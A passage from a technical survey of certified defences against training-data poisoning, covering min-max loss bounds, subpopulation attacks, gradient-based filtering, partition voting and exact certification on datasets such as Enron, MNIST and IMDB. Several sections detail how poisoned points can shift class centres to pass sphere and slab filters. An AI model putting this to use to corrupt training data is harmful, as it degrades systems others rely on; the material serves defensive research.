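The guarantee is weaker still for text. In their Enron experiments, Koh and colleagues use a penalty with λ = 0.09 instead of a cap, but the penalty still limits the length of θ. Zero weights would give a total loss of 1 whatever the attacker adds, so the penalty on the trained weights can't exceed 1, and θ can't be longer than √(2/λ), or about 4.7. The word-count vector for an email of 100 different words, each used once, has length 10. With ρR = 47, the gap is about 2.4.

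The formula also makes the bound slightly too small, for two reasons. First, the 2017 paper states the bound in both directions, but Kakade and colleagues limit only how far the test loss can exceed the training loss. A certificate needs only that direction, but covering both with the same δ would make the bound about 4% larger. Second, the theorem behind the bound requires an upper limit on the loss, and the hinge loss can reach 1 + ρR, not ρR. Correcting this adds about 0.01 to the bound for MNIST-1-7 and 0.03 for Dogfish.

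The real gap can still be small. With ρ = 10 and R = 10, the formula allows a gap of about 5 on Enron, but the gap with the message numbers was 0.16. The theorem shows that step (i) is safe with enough data and short enough weights, but for a certified loss of 0.1 on these datasets, we need other evidence that the gap is small.

A defender can get some of that evidence by holding back clean data and testing the poisoned model on it. The model doesn't depend on the held-back points, so the defender only needs a bound for that one model. With 2,000 held-back images, there is less than a 5% chance that the measured error rate is more than 3 percentage points below the true one. But this tests a single attack, and a certificate has to cover every attack. The test also requires that the attacker hasn't seen the held-back data. In the 2018 experiments, the attacker uses the test set to construct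 decoy parameters, so some of the measured damage may be specific to those test points.

### Too few examples or too little control of the weights

The 2017 tutorial *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* describes how the gap between training and test loss shrinks with more data and grows with the capacity of the model. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it equals the number of parameters. By this measure, capacity exceeds the number of examples for Enron (more than 5,100 features for 4,137 emails), Dogfish (2,048 for 1,800 images), and IMDB (89,527 for 25,000 reviews), but not for MNIST-1-7, which has 784 features.

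The bound of Kakade and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't include the number of features. It depends instead on the cap on the weights. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that a margin is meaningless until the scale of the weights is fixed, because doubling every weight doubles every margin without changing any decision. A defender without a cap can therefore bring the hinge loss to zero on any training set that some linear classifier separates, even if many clean points are barely on the right side of the boundary. Similar test points will fall just on the wrong side, and the large weights will make the losses on those points large.

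This invalidates the certificate. With 3% poison, the Enron training set has 4,261 emails, still fewer than the number of features, so without a cap some θ may well fit all of them, including the poison. The combined training loss of such an attack is zero, but its test loss could exceed U*.

The bound also assumes that the clean points are independent draws, so the effective number of examples can be smaller than the actual count when many of them are near-duplicates. For example, a thousand near-identical copies of a newsletter carry much less information than a thousand unrelated emails.

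A defender can shrink the gap by lowering ρ, but forcing the weights to be shorter also makes the data harder to fit, which raises U*. The guarantee on the test loss is the sum of the gap and U*, so the best ρ balances them. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made their attacks more harmful against a distance filter, and took this as a sign that the attacks do not exploit overfitting.

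### Test data from another distribution

Uniform convergence compares the training data with fresh data from the same source. If spammers change their wording after the defender has collected the training set, the certificate applies only to the old kind of mail. For example, if 5% of next year's mail is of a new kind, and the model's average loss on it is 3, that mail adds about 0.15 to the test loss, although the training loss hasn't changed.

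A similar problem arises when a defender applies a certificate to a deployed system. Computing U* requires clean data, which the system's operator presumably lacks. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the design stage, where a developer can test a defence on known datasets to gain confidence in it. The uniform convergence bound doesn't extend the certificate from those datasets to the operator's own data.

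A targeted attacker wants to raise the loss on a particular group, whose distribution differs from that of the whole population. Suppose a model gets 5% of all inputs wrong, and an attacker makes it fail on every member of a group that forms 1% of the population. The average error rises from 5% to 5.95%. If the group's average hinge loss is 2, it contributes only 0.02 to the clean training loss. In the one-dimensional example above, 3% poison raised the combined training loss to 0.09, so a min-max attacker choosing between the two attacks would prefer that one, even though it caused no errors.

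The method would not work even if the attacker targeted the group's loss directly, because the defender would still minimise the loss on all the data. The two sides would no longer share an objective, and the problem would be bilevel again. Koh and colleagues therefore restrict the min-max attack to indiscriminate poisoning, while their gradient attack works with any choice of test data.

The certificate on the average loss still holds here, but it is weak for small groups. The average loss of a group with population share p is at most the overall test loss divided by p. An overall loss of 0.1 limits the error rate to 20% for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the bound is 1,000%, so it doesn't restrict the error rate.

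Such attacks are feasible. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that target one group and are designed to leave everyone else's results unchanged. The attacker picks a rule that defines the group. If the rule selects everyone, the attack is indiscriminate, and if it selects a single input, the attack is an ordinary targeted one. The attack also has to work on new members of the group. *Fragile Giants* (2024) likewise distinguishes a target distribution from a fixed list of target points.

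In one experiment, the defender trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker had a separate 25,000 pictures, but not the defender's training data. The attacker trained a similar network, grouped the pictures into 100 clusters by how the network represented them, and chose one cluster to attack. The poison was the attacker's pictures from that cluster, all with the same wrong label.

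With 126 poisoned pictures, about 0.5% of the training set, the error on the worst-hit cluster rose by 74 percentage points. The average rise across the five worst-hit clusters was 62 points. Each cluster held about 1% of the pictures, so a rise of that size adds only about 0.6 points to the overall error. Accuracy on the other pictures fell by 1.3 points on average, so the overall error rose by only about 2 points.

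These were the most vulnerable clusters. Jagielski and colleagues note that some groups are hard to attack and that none fell to zero accuracy, even with twice as many poisoned points as clean points from the group. On a census dataset used to predict income, an attack of that size cut accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) later tested stronger attacks on the same census data and still found large differences in vulnerability between groups.

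Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot avoid the problem. If a learner labels each group using only that group's training points, an attacker only has to outnumber those points with poisoned ones. For a group with population share p and a training set of n points, fewer than 2pn poisoned points are enough with high probability. For a 1% group in a training set of 25,000, that is under 500 points, while an attacker with a 3% budget would have 750.

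### Filters that discard useful clean data

Step (iii) assumes that the defender trains on all the clean points. Suppose that the filter discards a share r of them. The defender then minimises the loss on the poison and the remaining clean points, and the lowest value of that loss is at most M. The discarded points still count towards the clean training loss, so

L_clean(θ̂) ≤ M + r × (average loss on the discarded clean points)

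If the filter discards 5% of the clean data and the trained model's average loss on those points is 2, the extra term is 0.1, which is as much as the entire certified loss on the image datasets. The term is large if the discarded emails were the only examples of an unusual kind of legitimate mail. Ignoring the term invalidates the certificate but doesn't weaken the attack.

Jagielski and colleagues give an example with TRIM, a defence that trains a model, discards the points with the highest loss and repeats. Their artificial dataset has three groups of 20 clean points, and the attacker adds 30 poisoned points to one group. The poisoned points outnumber the clean points in that group, so the model tends to fit the poison and the clean points have higher loss. TRIM then discards clean points, which makes the attack more effective.

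They also attacked a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. TRIM removed all of the damage to one cluster, where the attack had raised the error by 48 points. In another cluster, the damage rose from 24 points to 26. A defence called activation clustering, designed to find backdoors, caught every poisoned photograph but discarded 25.7% of the training set. The damage to the attacked cluster fell only from 22 points to 19, and the error on other photographs rose by 3.8 points. Both defences depend on the trained model, so a certificate for a fixed filter wouldn't cover them, but the results give an idea of how much training data and accuracy can be lost by filtering.

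### Training that doesn't reach the minimum

The certificate assumes that the defender finds the best possible weights, which is a safe assumption for an SVM but not for a neural network. If training ends with a loss above the minimum, the clean training loss can exceed U* by up to that difference.

If the network instead fits every point, its combined loss is close to zero, so training has nearly reached the minimum. But the clean training loss is then also close to zero, whatever the attacker has done, and the argument rests entirely on step (i). Training loss is also least informative about test loss for networks this flexible.

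Non-convex training also makes the effect of an attack harder to predict. In the census experiments, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a neural network with ten hidden units. When they doubled the poison from one to two poisoned points per clean point in the group, the damage to the worst-hit group fell from 47 to 25 percentage points. They suspect the non-convex loss caused this.

### Loss and error rate

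The attacker wants to cause test errors and uses high loss as a proxy for them. A mismatch between loss and errors weakens the attack but leaves the certificate valid. The average hinge loss is never below the error rate, so a test loss of 0.1 means an error rate of at most 10%. In logistic regression, a misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so the defender must divide the certified loss by 0.69 to bound the error rate.

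However, a high loss doesn't guarantee many errors. For example, a model that gives every email a margin of 0.4 has an average hinge loss of 0.6 and makes no mistakes. Another model could have almost the same loss by giving 60% of emails a margin just below zero and the rest a margin above 1, but it would misclassify that 60%.

The 2017 experiments with data-fitted filters show a milder mismatch between test loss and error rate. With 30% poison, the attack on MNIST-1-7 produced a test loss of 0.69 and an error rate of 40%. On Dogfish, the test loss was only slightly lower, at 0.59, but the error rate was just 22%.

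The hinge loss also keeps growing as a misclassified point moves further from the boundary. An attacker who maximises it may therefore use part of the poisoning budget to make existing mistakes worse. The logistic loss grows in the same way. This fits the Spambase result of Costa and colleagues, where extra poison raised the loss but barely changed the accuracy.

Kakade and colleagues also bound the error rate without using the hinge loss. For every allowed model and every γ > 0, the test error rate is at most the share of training points with a margin below γ, plus 4ρR/(γ√n) and some smaller terms. But this share, like the error count, jumps as the weights change, so the min-max algorithm can't optimise it.

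Poison that the model never fits likewise weakens the attack and leaves the certificate valid. An attacker can regain some of the lost effect by generating several candidate attacks, training a model on each, and keeping the one that does the most damage on clean data. This requires some of the retraining that the min-max method was meant to avoid, but only one run per candidate instead of one for every small change to a poisoned point.

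## Theory: guarantees that do not rely on the training loss

The min-max bound limits the test loss only if the clean training loss is close to the test loss. Other researchers have bounded the harm from poisoning without using the training loss as a stand-in. Some of them prove limits on what any defender can achieve, and others give certificates for particular training methods.

### How much error is unavoidable

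Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that draws training examples one at a time. On each draw, there is a probability η that an attacker with unlimited computing power chooses the example. They proved that if η is ε/(1 + ε) or higher, no learner that produces a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same input the same label, can guarantee an error rate below ε on every data distribution. More data or computation doesn't help. An attacker who adds ε poisoned points per clean point controls ε/(1 + ε) of the combined set. At a poisoned fraction of 3%, such a learner therefore can't guarantee an error rate below 3%.

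The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. For example, suppose users regard a newsletter that makes up 3% of all mail as spam, but nothing in the other emails reveals this. A set of 1,000 clean emails then includes 30 copies labelled "spam", and the attacker adds 30 copies labelled "legitimate". If users had instead regarded the newsletter as legitimate, the attacker could have added 30 copies labelled "spam", and the learner would have received the same training set. Whichever label the filter gives the newsletter, it is wrong in one of the two cases, and then it misclassifies 3% of all mail.

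A filter that flips a coin whenever the newsletter arrives would misclassify only 1.5% of mail in either case. Blanc (2026) proved more generally, in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, that with enough data a randomised classifier can guarantee a worst-case error of about ε/2, half the best that a deterministic one can guarantee. Blanc also shows that if no single input occurs often, as the newsletter does, a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomised one.

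These limits exist because the attacker chooses the bad examples. When label errors are random, many learners can still reach any desired accuracy at any error rate below one half, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes.

### When the learner adds to the damage

A defender can nearly match the deterministic limit by choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the combined training set. If some allowed classifier gets every clean point right, it makes at most εn training errors, all on poisoned points. The classifier with the fewest errors makes no more than that, so it gets at most εn of the n clean points wrong, an error rate of at most ε. This is step (ii) of the min-max derivation with errors in place of losses. The defender still needs enough data for the error rate on clean training points to match the error rate on new ones.

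The argument fails for the hinge loss, because one poisoned point far from the boundary can outweigh many clean points. In the one-dimensional example with a filter that admits points up to |x| = 50, slightly more than 2% poison makes an SVM misclassify every clean point. A defender who minimized the number of training errors instead would keep the correct classifier until the poisoned points outnumbered the clean ones. Damage well above ε can therefore come from the defender's training method as well as the poison.

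Even so, the defender may not have been able to avoid it easily. Kearns and Li showed that even for rules that only require several yes-or-no features to hold at once, approaching the limit quickly with a rule of the same kind would require a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a standard hard problem. Blanc's guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, and the Enron data has fewer emails than features.

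### Removing points whose gradients line up

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, developed a faster defence with a guarantee of its own. Sever trains the usual model and then looks at each point's gradient, which describes how strongly and in which direction that point pulls on the weights. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient.
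3. Find the direction along which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the scores are too large in total, remove the points with the highest scores and start again.

To move the weights far, poisoned points need gradients that are large and point the same way. Suppose the poison makes up a share ε of the data and its gradients are displaced by Δ in some direction. This shifts the average gradient by about εΔ and adds about εΔ² to the variance in that direction. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the defender can set the threshold at a few times σ². Poison that stays below the threshold has a Δ of at most about σ/√ε, so it shifts the average gradient by at most about σ√ε.

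Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns weights at which the slope of the test loss is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any inaccuracy in training. If the loss is convex and the weights lie within a radius r, the test loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times σ√ε·r. The number of features d doesn't appear in either bound. Naive outlier removal tolerates a poisoned share of only about 1/√d, which is 1.4% for Enron's 5,116 features if we ignore constants.

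The proof requires the average gradient of the clean sample to be close to the true average at every allowed θ, though it doesn't compare training loss with test loss. The clean gradients must also have limited variance in every direction, and Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often varies strongly in a few directions. Their theorem for the hinge loss needs on the order of d/ε examples. For Enron at ε = 3%, that is about 170,000 emails, compared with the 4,137 available. The extra loss the theorem allows grows with the fourth root of ε, which is 0.42 at 3% before constants, so the guarantee is too weak to give a useful certificate for Enron.

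The 2018 experiments were more encouraging. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran Koh and colleagues' attack on Enron with 96 different settings. With 1% poison, Sever's test error was 7.3% in the worst setting, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives, which included simpler filters and no defence. With 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5%. In the first round, the model had classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so they had zero gradient and Sever couldn't detect them. The model began to misclassify them only after Sever had removed other poisoned emails. A third round brought the error down to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that Sever had handled worst.

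However, the tested version of Sever removed a fixed share of points per round, while the proof covers a version with a random threshold. The defender also used the true value of ε to decide how many points to remove, and the attack wasn't designed to evade Sever.

### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) needs no assumptions about the distribution of the data. The defender splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A hash function computes a number from each training point's content, and that number determines the point's part. Adding a point therefore changes only one part and can affect only one vote.

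Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that an email is spam, and each added point can switch at most one vote. After 19 additions, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, so no attack of that size can change the result. A twentieth addition could produce a tie.

This holds for neural networks and any kind of poison, but training must be deterministic. Levine and Feizi sort the points within each part and fix the random seed, so a change in one part cannot affect the others. Altering an existing point counts as one removal and one addition, so it uses two units of the attacker's budget.

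The operator of a spam filter can compute this certificate from the training set as received, whereas the min-max bound requires clean data. If at most 19 of the received points are poisoned, removing them couldn't change a 70-to-30 vote either. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) calls guarantees like this certificate pointwise. They show that poison didn't change a particular prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.

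To bound test accuracy, the defender trains on clean data and measures the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with a large enough lead to survive m additions. No attack with m additions can push accuracy on the test set below that share. As with held-back data, the defender can extend this guarantee to new inputs without a bound that covers every possible model. With 10,000 test images, the share among new inputs is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured share, with 95% confidence.

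The bound is loose against indiscriminate attacks because it lets the attacker use the whole budget separately on each test input, while a real attacker has to choose one set of poisoned points for all of them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reviews later work on "hash bagging", which tries to improve collective robustness, meaning robustness across all test inputs to a single poisoned set.

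Partition voting also lowers accuracy, because each model is trained on so little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for all ten MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
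|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

With 1,200 parts, each MNIST model is trained on about 50 images, and the vote is still accurate because digits are easy to recognise. On CIFAR-10, nine added images are 0.018% of the training set. Going from 50 to 250 parts weakens the certificate because the models become too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

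If the attacker can only change labels, the defender can trust the images and let every model learn features from all of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts then rises to 90.9%, so most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the shortage of data. On the 1-against-7 digit task, a version of this method is 95.5% accurate, and every image it classifies correctly is still classified correctly after any 5,952 of the 13,007 labels are changed. With 4% of labels changed on the same task, Rosenfeld's earlier method certified 75% accuracy, while an undefended network did worse than guessing.

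*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by using each training point in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on the amount of poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models need as few examples as possible to learn.

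### Bounding ordinary gradient training

Most defenders train one model on all their data by gradient descent. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) bounds the effect of poison on this kind of training, including for neural networks. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, tracks a lower and an upper limit for every weight, both starting at the weight's initial value. At each training step, the method bounds the gradients that the data could produce for any weights within the limits, adds the worst effect of up to n poisoned points, and moves the limits accordingly.

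At the end of training, every model the attacker could have produced lies within the limits, so the defender can bound the worst test error of any weights within them. The loss doesn't have to be convex, and training doesn't have to reach the minimum. But if the attacker can add arbitrary points, the defender has to clip the gradients to cap each point's effect on a training step. Otherwise a single extreme point could move a weight arbitrarily far.

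The main difficulty is that the limits drift apart during training. Suppose the step size is 0.01, gradients are capped at 1, and each batch has 100 points, one of them poisoned. That poison alone then widens the gap between a weight's limits by up to 0.0002 per step, or 0.2 after 1,000 steps. A wider gap also loosens the gradient bounds in later steps. The method also picks the worst poisoned points separately for each weight, although the same points are unlikely to be the worst for all of them.

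*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses one framework for poisoning certificates, machine unlearning (removing the influence of selected data) and differential privacy (limiting the influence of any single record). Other recent certificates cover different attacks, such as the backdoor attacks in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

### Exact certification

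*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) removes the looseness for very small problems. It formulates the attack, the training run and the test as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each training point records whether the attacker has changed it. Constraints reproduce every gradient step exactly, and a yes-or-no variable for each test input records the final model's prediction. The objective can be the number of test errors, so the attacker doesn't need a loss as a proxy.

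Like the solver that Costa and colleagues used, this one returns an attack and an upper bound on all others. When the two meet, the attack is provably the worst possible. The formulation covers neural networks, several types of poisoning (changed labels, limited changes to features, and replacement of points with arbitrary ones from a bounded region) and attacks that maximise training loss. All of the experiments use linear models, though:

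| Dataset | Training points | Test points | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | 20 | replace up to 8 points |
| Halfmoons (artificial data) | 100 | 40 | change labels |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 89 | shift up to 50 target values |

Each run had a limit of one hour on eight processor threads. On Halfmoons, the solver proved optimality for up to five changed labels out of 100, where there are about 75 million ways to choose five. For six or more changes, it still returned a valid upper bound, but not necessarily a tight one. The Iris model trained for only 16 gradient steps. On Diabetes, the attacker maximised the training loss summed over the whole training run, and the optimal attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

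On these datasets, earlier interval-based certificates guaranteed only 0% test accuracy, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the datasets' small size. Their own certificate applies to one random seed and one fixed order of the training data. The attacker knows the test points. Iris has only 20 test points, so each error changes the error rate by 5 percentage points.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who changes labels to control the prediction for a single input. They asked how few changes would allow some linear classifier to fit all the labels and give the attacker's chosen answer. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-hard, so exact methods are unlikely to scale to every dataset. Gupta and colleagues therefore split the data into small parts, solved each exactly and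 added up the results to get a lower bound on the number of changes needed.

### Comparison with the min-max bound

| Method | What it limits | Main conditions | Tightness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max bound | average test loss | clean data, convex loss, fixed filter, small gap between training and test loss | close to the worst training loss, but can be loose for test loss | 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 features |
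| Sever | slope of the test loss, or the loss itself if convex | limited variance of clean gradients, enough data | unspecified constants | 4,137 emails with 5,116 features |
| Partition voting | changes to each prediction | deterministic training, known limit on the number of poisoned points | loose against indiscriminate attacks | 60,000 images |
| Abstract Gradient Training | any measure of harm computed from the final weights | fixed seed and data order, clipping against arbitrary points | can be very loose | neural networks |
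| Exact program | the chosen measure of harm, such as errors on given test points | fixed seed and data order | exact if the solver finishes | 80 to 320 training points |

Partition voting requires the fewest conditions, but its certificates cover less poison than the min-max experiments use. For MNIST, ε = 3% means 1,800 added images, and even a unanimous vote among 3,000 models can't be certified against more than 1,500. Certifying against all 1,800 would take at least 3,600 models, each trained on about 17 images.

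The min-max bound remains useful at much higher values of ε if its conditions hold. On two image datasets, the certified loss U* stayed below 0.1 with 30% poison and an oracle filter, although Kearns and Li's limit at that level is an error rate of 30%. The results are compatible because the attacker in Kearns and Li's proof faces no filter. U* includes 0.3 times the highest loss of any feasible point, so that loss must have been below about 0.33. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the filter must have excluded every point that the certifying model would misclassify.

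Partition voting has the advantage against targeted attacks on small groups because its vote certificate applies to each member separately, so the group's size doesn't matter.

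## Experiments: certified bounds and why datasets differ

In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues tested their method on support vector machines for four tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test error without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 1% |
| Dogfish | photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% |
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% |
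| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% |

The Dogfish features come from Inception-v3, an existing image network. The 2017 paper gives 5,166 features for Enron, slightly more than the 2018 figure used here.

### The sphere and slab filters

The defender in these experiments combines the two distance filters described earlier. Write μ_y for the centre of the class with label y and μ_−y for the centre of the other class. A point x with label y has to meet both conditions:

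sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

slab: |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

The slab condition measures distance only along the line between the centres, so the points that satisfy it lie between two parallel planes. The defender sets r_y and s_y to keep a chosen share of the clean data, such as 70%.

The sphere filter is weak on its own when there are many features. If each of 784 features has a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical point lies about 7 from its class centre (0.25 × √784). When the two class centres are only 5 apart, a sphere wide enough for typical points also contains the centre of the other class. An attacker could put mislabelled points at that centre, and only the slab filter would stop them.

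Both filters ignore the fact that clean data vary more in some directions than in others. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked whether a defender who knows the true centres could build a better filter from the covariance, which describes this variation. Steinhardt and colleagues list such filters as a possible extension. The algorithm works with any filter for which the attacker can efficiently find the feasible point with the highest loss.

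### Results with an oracle filter

With an oracle filter and up to 30% poison (about 3,900 images for MNIST-1-7), no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised test error above 4% on either image task. They certified that no attack could raise it above 7% on MNIST-1-7 or 10% on Dogfish. They present these as bounds on test error, but the bounds depend on the approximations in steps (i) and (iii).

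The certificate was tight for the training loss, since the attack forced a loss that almost matched the upper bound U*. Except at small ε, the trained model also fitted the poison almost perfectly, so nearly all of the combined loss came from clean images and step (ii) lost very little. Steinhardt and colleagues think the model could fit any point that passed the filter without getting much worse on the clean data. Most of the poison was close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set.

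In the experiments, the min-max attack did more damage than two others. One inserted copies of clean points with flipped labels. The other used gradient ascent on the test loss and seemed to get stuck in local maxima.

For the image datasets, Steinhardt and colleagues did not require inputs to be valid images. The certificate still holds, but some of the measured damage may come from impossible images. Suya and colleagues list such invalid points as a weakness of earlier evaluations.

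On IMDB, by contrast, 3% poison (750 reviews) raised the test error from 12% to 23%, although every poisoned review had passed the oracle filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words. Each irrelevant word increases the typical distance of a clean review from its class centre without moving the two centres apart. The defender therefore needs a wider sphere, which gives the attacker more room.

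### Why the bound is loose on text

On both text datasets, there was a large gap between the attack and the upper bound, partly because the bound allows fractional word counts.

Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 words a weight of 0.01 towards "legitimate", and the filter accepts points up to 10 from a centre where all these word counts are close to zero. An attacker writing a poisoned "spam" email can use 100 of the words once each, which puts the email 10 from the centre and lowers its spam score by 1. With fractional counts, the attacker could use 0.1 of every word, which gives a point that is also 10 from the centre but lowers the score by 10. A bound that allows fractional counts would have to cover this second point, even though nobody can send such an email.

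Rounding also weakens the attack. If the attacker rounds each 0.1 up to 1 with 10% probability, the email contains about 1,000 of the words and lies about 32 from the centre, so the filter discards it. The attacker has to start from a less extreme point for the rounded email to pass the filter.

The 2017 attack on IMDB was probably much weaker than the strongest possible one, since Koh and colleagues reached 29% error with the same amount of poison a year later, though against different filters.

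Narrowing the gap between the upper bound and the best attack found requires improving both. When Sosnin and colleagues (2026) used their exact solver on the Iris dataset, tighter limits on the model's possible scores brought the upper bound down faster but hardly improved the best attack found. To find strong attacks quickly, they added a local search that retrained the model on many candidate sets of poisoned points.

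### How poison moves the filter

Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a filter fitted to the data, so the poison could shift its class centres. With 30% poison, test error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish, compared with at most 4% for the oracle filter. Test loss on MNIST-1-7 was more than ten times as high as with the oracle filter.

For example, if each class has 50 clean points and the attacker adds 30 poisoned points in the same place, all labelled "negative", then poison makes up 37.5% of the negative class. The estimated centre of that class moves 37.5% of the way towards the poison, so the poison's distance from the new centre is 62.5% of its distance from the old one. The poison can therefore lie up to 1.6r from the true centre and still pass a sphere filter of radius r.

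The slab filter is easier to fool because the attacker can also turn the line between the centres. Put the clean negative centre at (0, 0), the positive centre at (1, 0) and the poison at (a, b). If poison makes up a share q of the negative class, the filter calculates

(1 − q) × (q(a² + b²) − a)

and accepts the poison if the absolute value is at most s. When q(a² + b²) = a, the result is zero and the poison passes however narrow the slab is.

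With q = 0.375, the attacker can place the poison at (1, 1.29). This point has the same first coordinate as the positive centre, so an oracle filter with s below 1 would discard it. But the poison moves the estimated negative centre to about (0.375, 0.48), which turns the line between the centres by about 38 degrees. The direction from the new negative centre to the poison is perpendicular to the new line, so the slab filter measures zero deviation. The sphere filter accepts the poison if its radius is at least 1.02.

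With 5% poison, the attacker controls only 5 of the 55 negative points. To pass an arbitrarily narrow slab in the same way, the poison would have to move sideways to (1, 3.16), and the sphere would need a radius of about 3. This fits the measurements, in which the highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12 with up to 5% poison, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were resilient.

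The condition for passing the slab filter contains squares of a and b, and the points that satisfy it need not form a convex set. But once q is fixed, the condition is linear in the inner products between the vectors involved, so the semidefinite program described earlier uses these inner products as its unknowns. Their matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that vectors with those inner products exist.

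After solving the program, the attacker reconstructs the four points from the three known vectors plus components at right angles to them. This requires a few spare dimensions, which a 784-pixel image has. Dividing the poison involves only three free numbers, so trying many random divisions covers the possibilities fairly well.

### Measuring why datasets differ

The oracle experiments suggested that an attack does more harm when the classes are close together and the feasible set is large. Suya and colleagues measured this in 2023. They removed the filters and let each feature of a poisoned point take any value within the range found in the data. They ran four attacks, including a min-max attack, with 3% poison. The attacks mostly did similar damage within each dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

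To explain the differences, they looked at the scores wᵀx, where w holds the weights of the clean-trained model:

- Sep is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- SD is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes, calculated from the average of the two class variances, weighted by class size.
- Size is the highest score of any feasible input minus the lowest.

Doubling w would double all three without changing any decision, so they compared the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. A higher value of either should make a dataset more robust. The table shows their results for support vector machines:

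| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase in percentage points | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income from census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
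| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The IMDB increase comes from Koh and colleagues' attacks on filtered data, because the attacks were too slow for Suya and colleagues to run themselves. An attack on unfiltered data might do more damage. The Dogfish error rates are computed on both training and test images.

The ratios separate the robust datasets from the vulnerable ones much better than the error rate without poison does. Adult has the highest error without poison, and 3% poison barely changes it. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary reduces the error without poison to nearly zero, but the dataset stays just as vulnerable.

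### What the theorems explain

For the hinge loss, the general bound that Suya and colleagues proved is the clean loss plus ε × (1 + Size). If the average scores of the two classes are +1 and −1, Sep is 2. A Sep/Size of 0.23, as on MNIST-1-7, then means a Size of about 8.7, and 3% poison adds 0.29 to the bound. Enron's ratio of 0.01 means a Size of 200, and the same amount of poison adds about 6. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound doesn't limit the error rate on Enron.

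For the two image datasets, Suya and colleagues tightened the bound by searching for better weights over 30,000 steps, much as in the min-max algorithm:

| Dataset, 3% poison, no filter | Upper bound on error | Highest error from any attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Dogfish | 34.9% | 8.7% |

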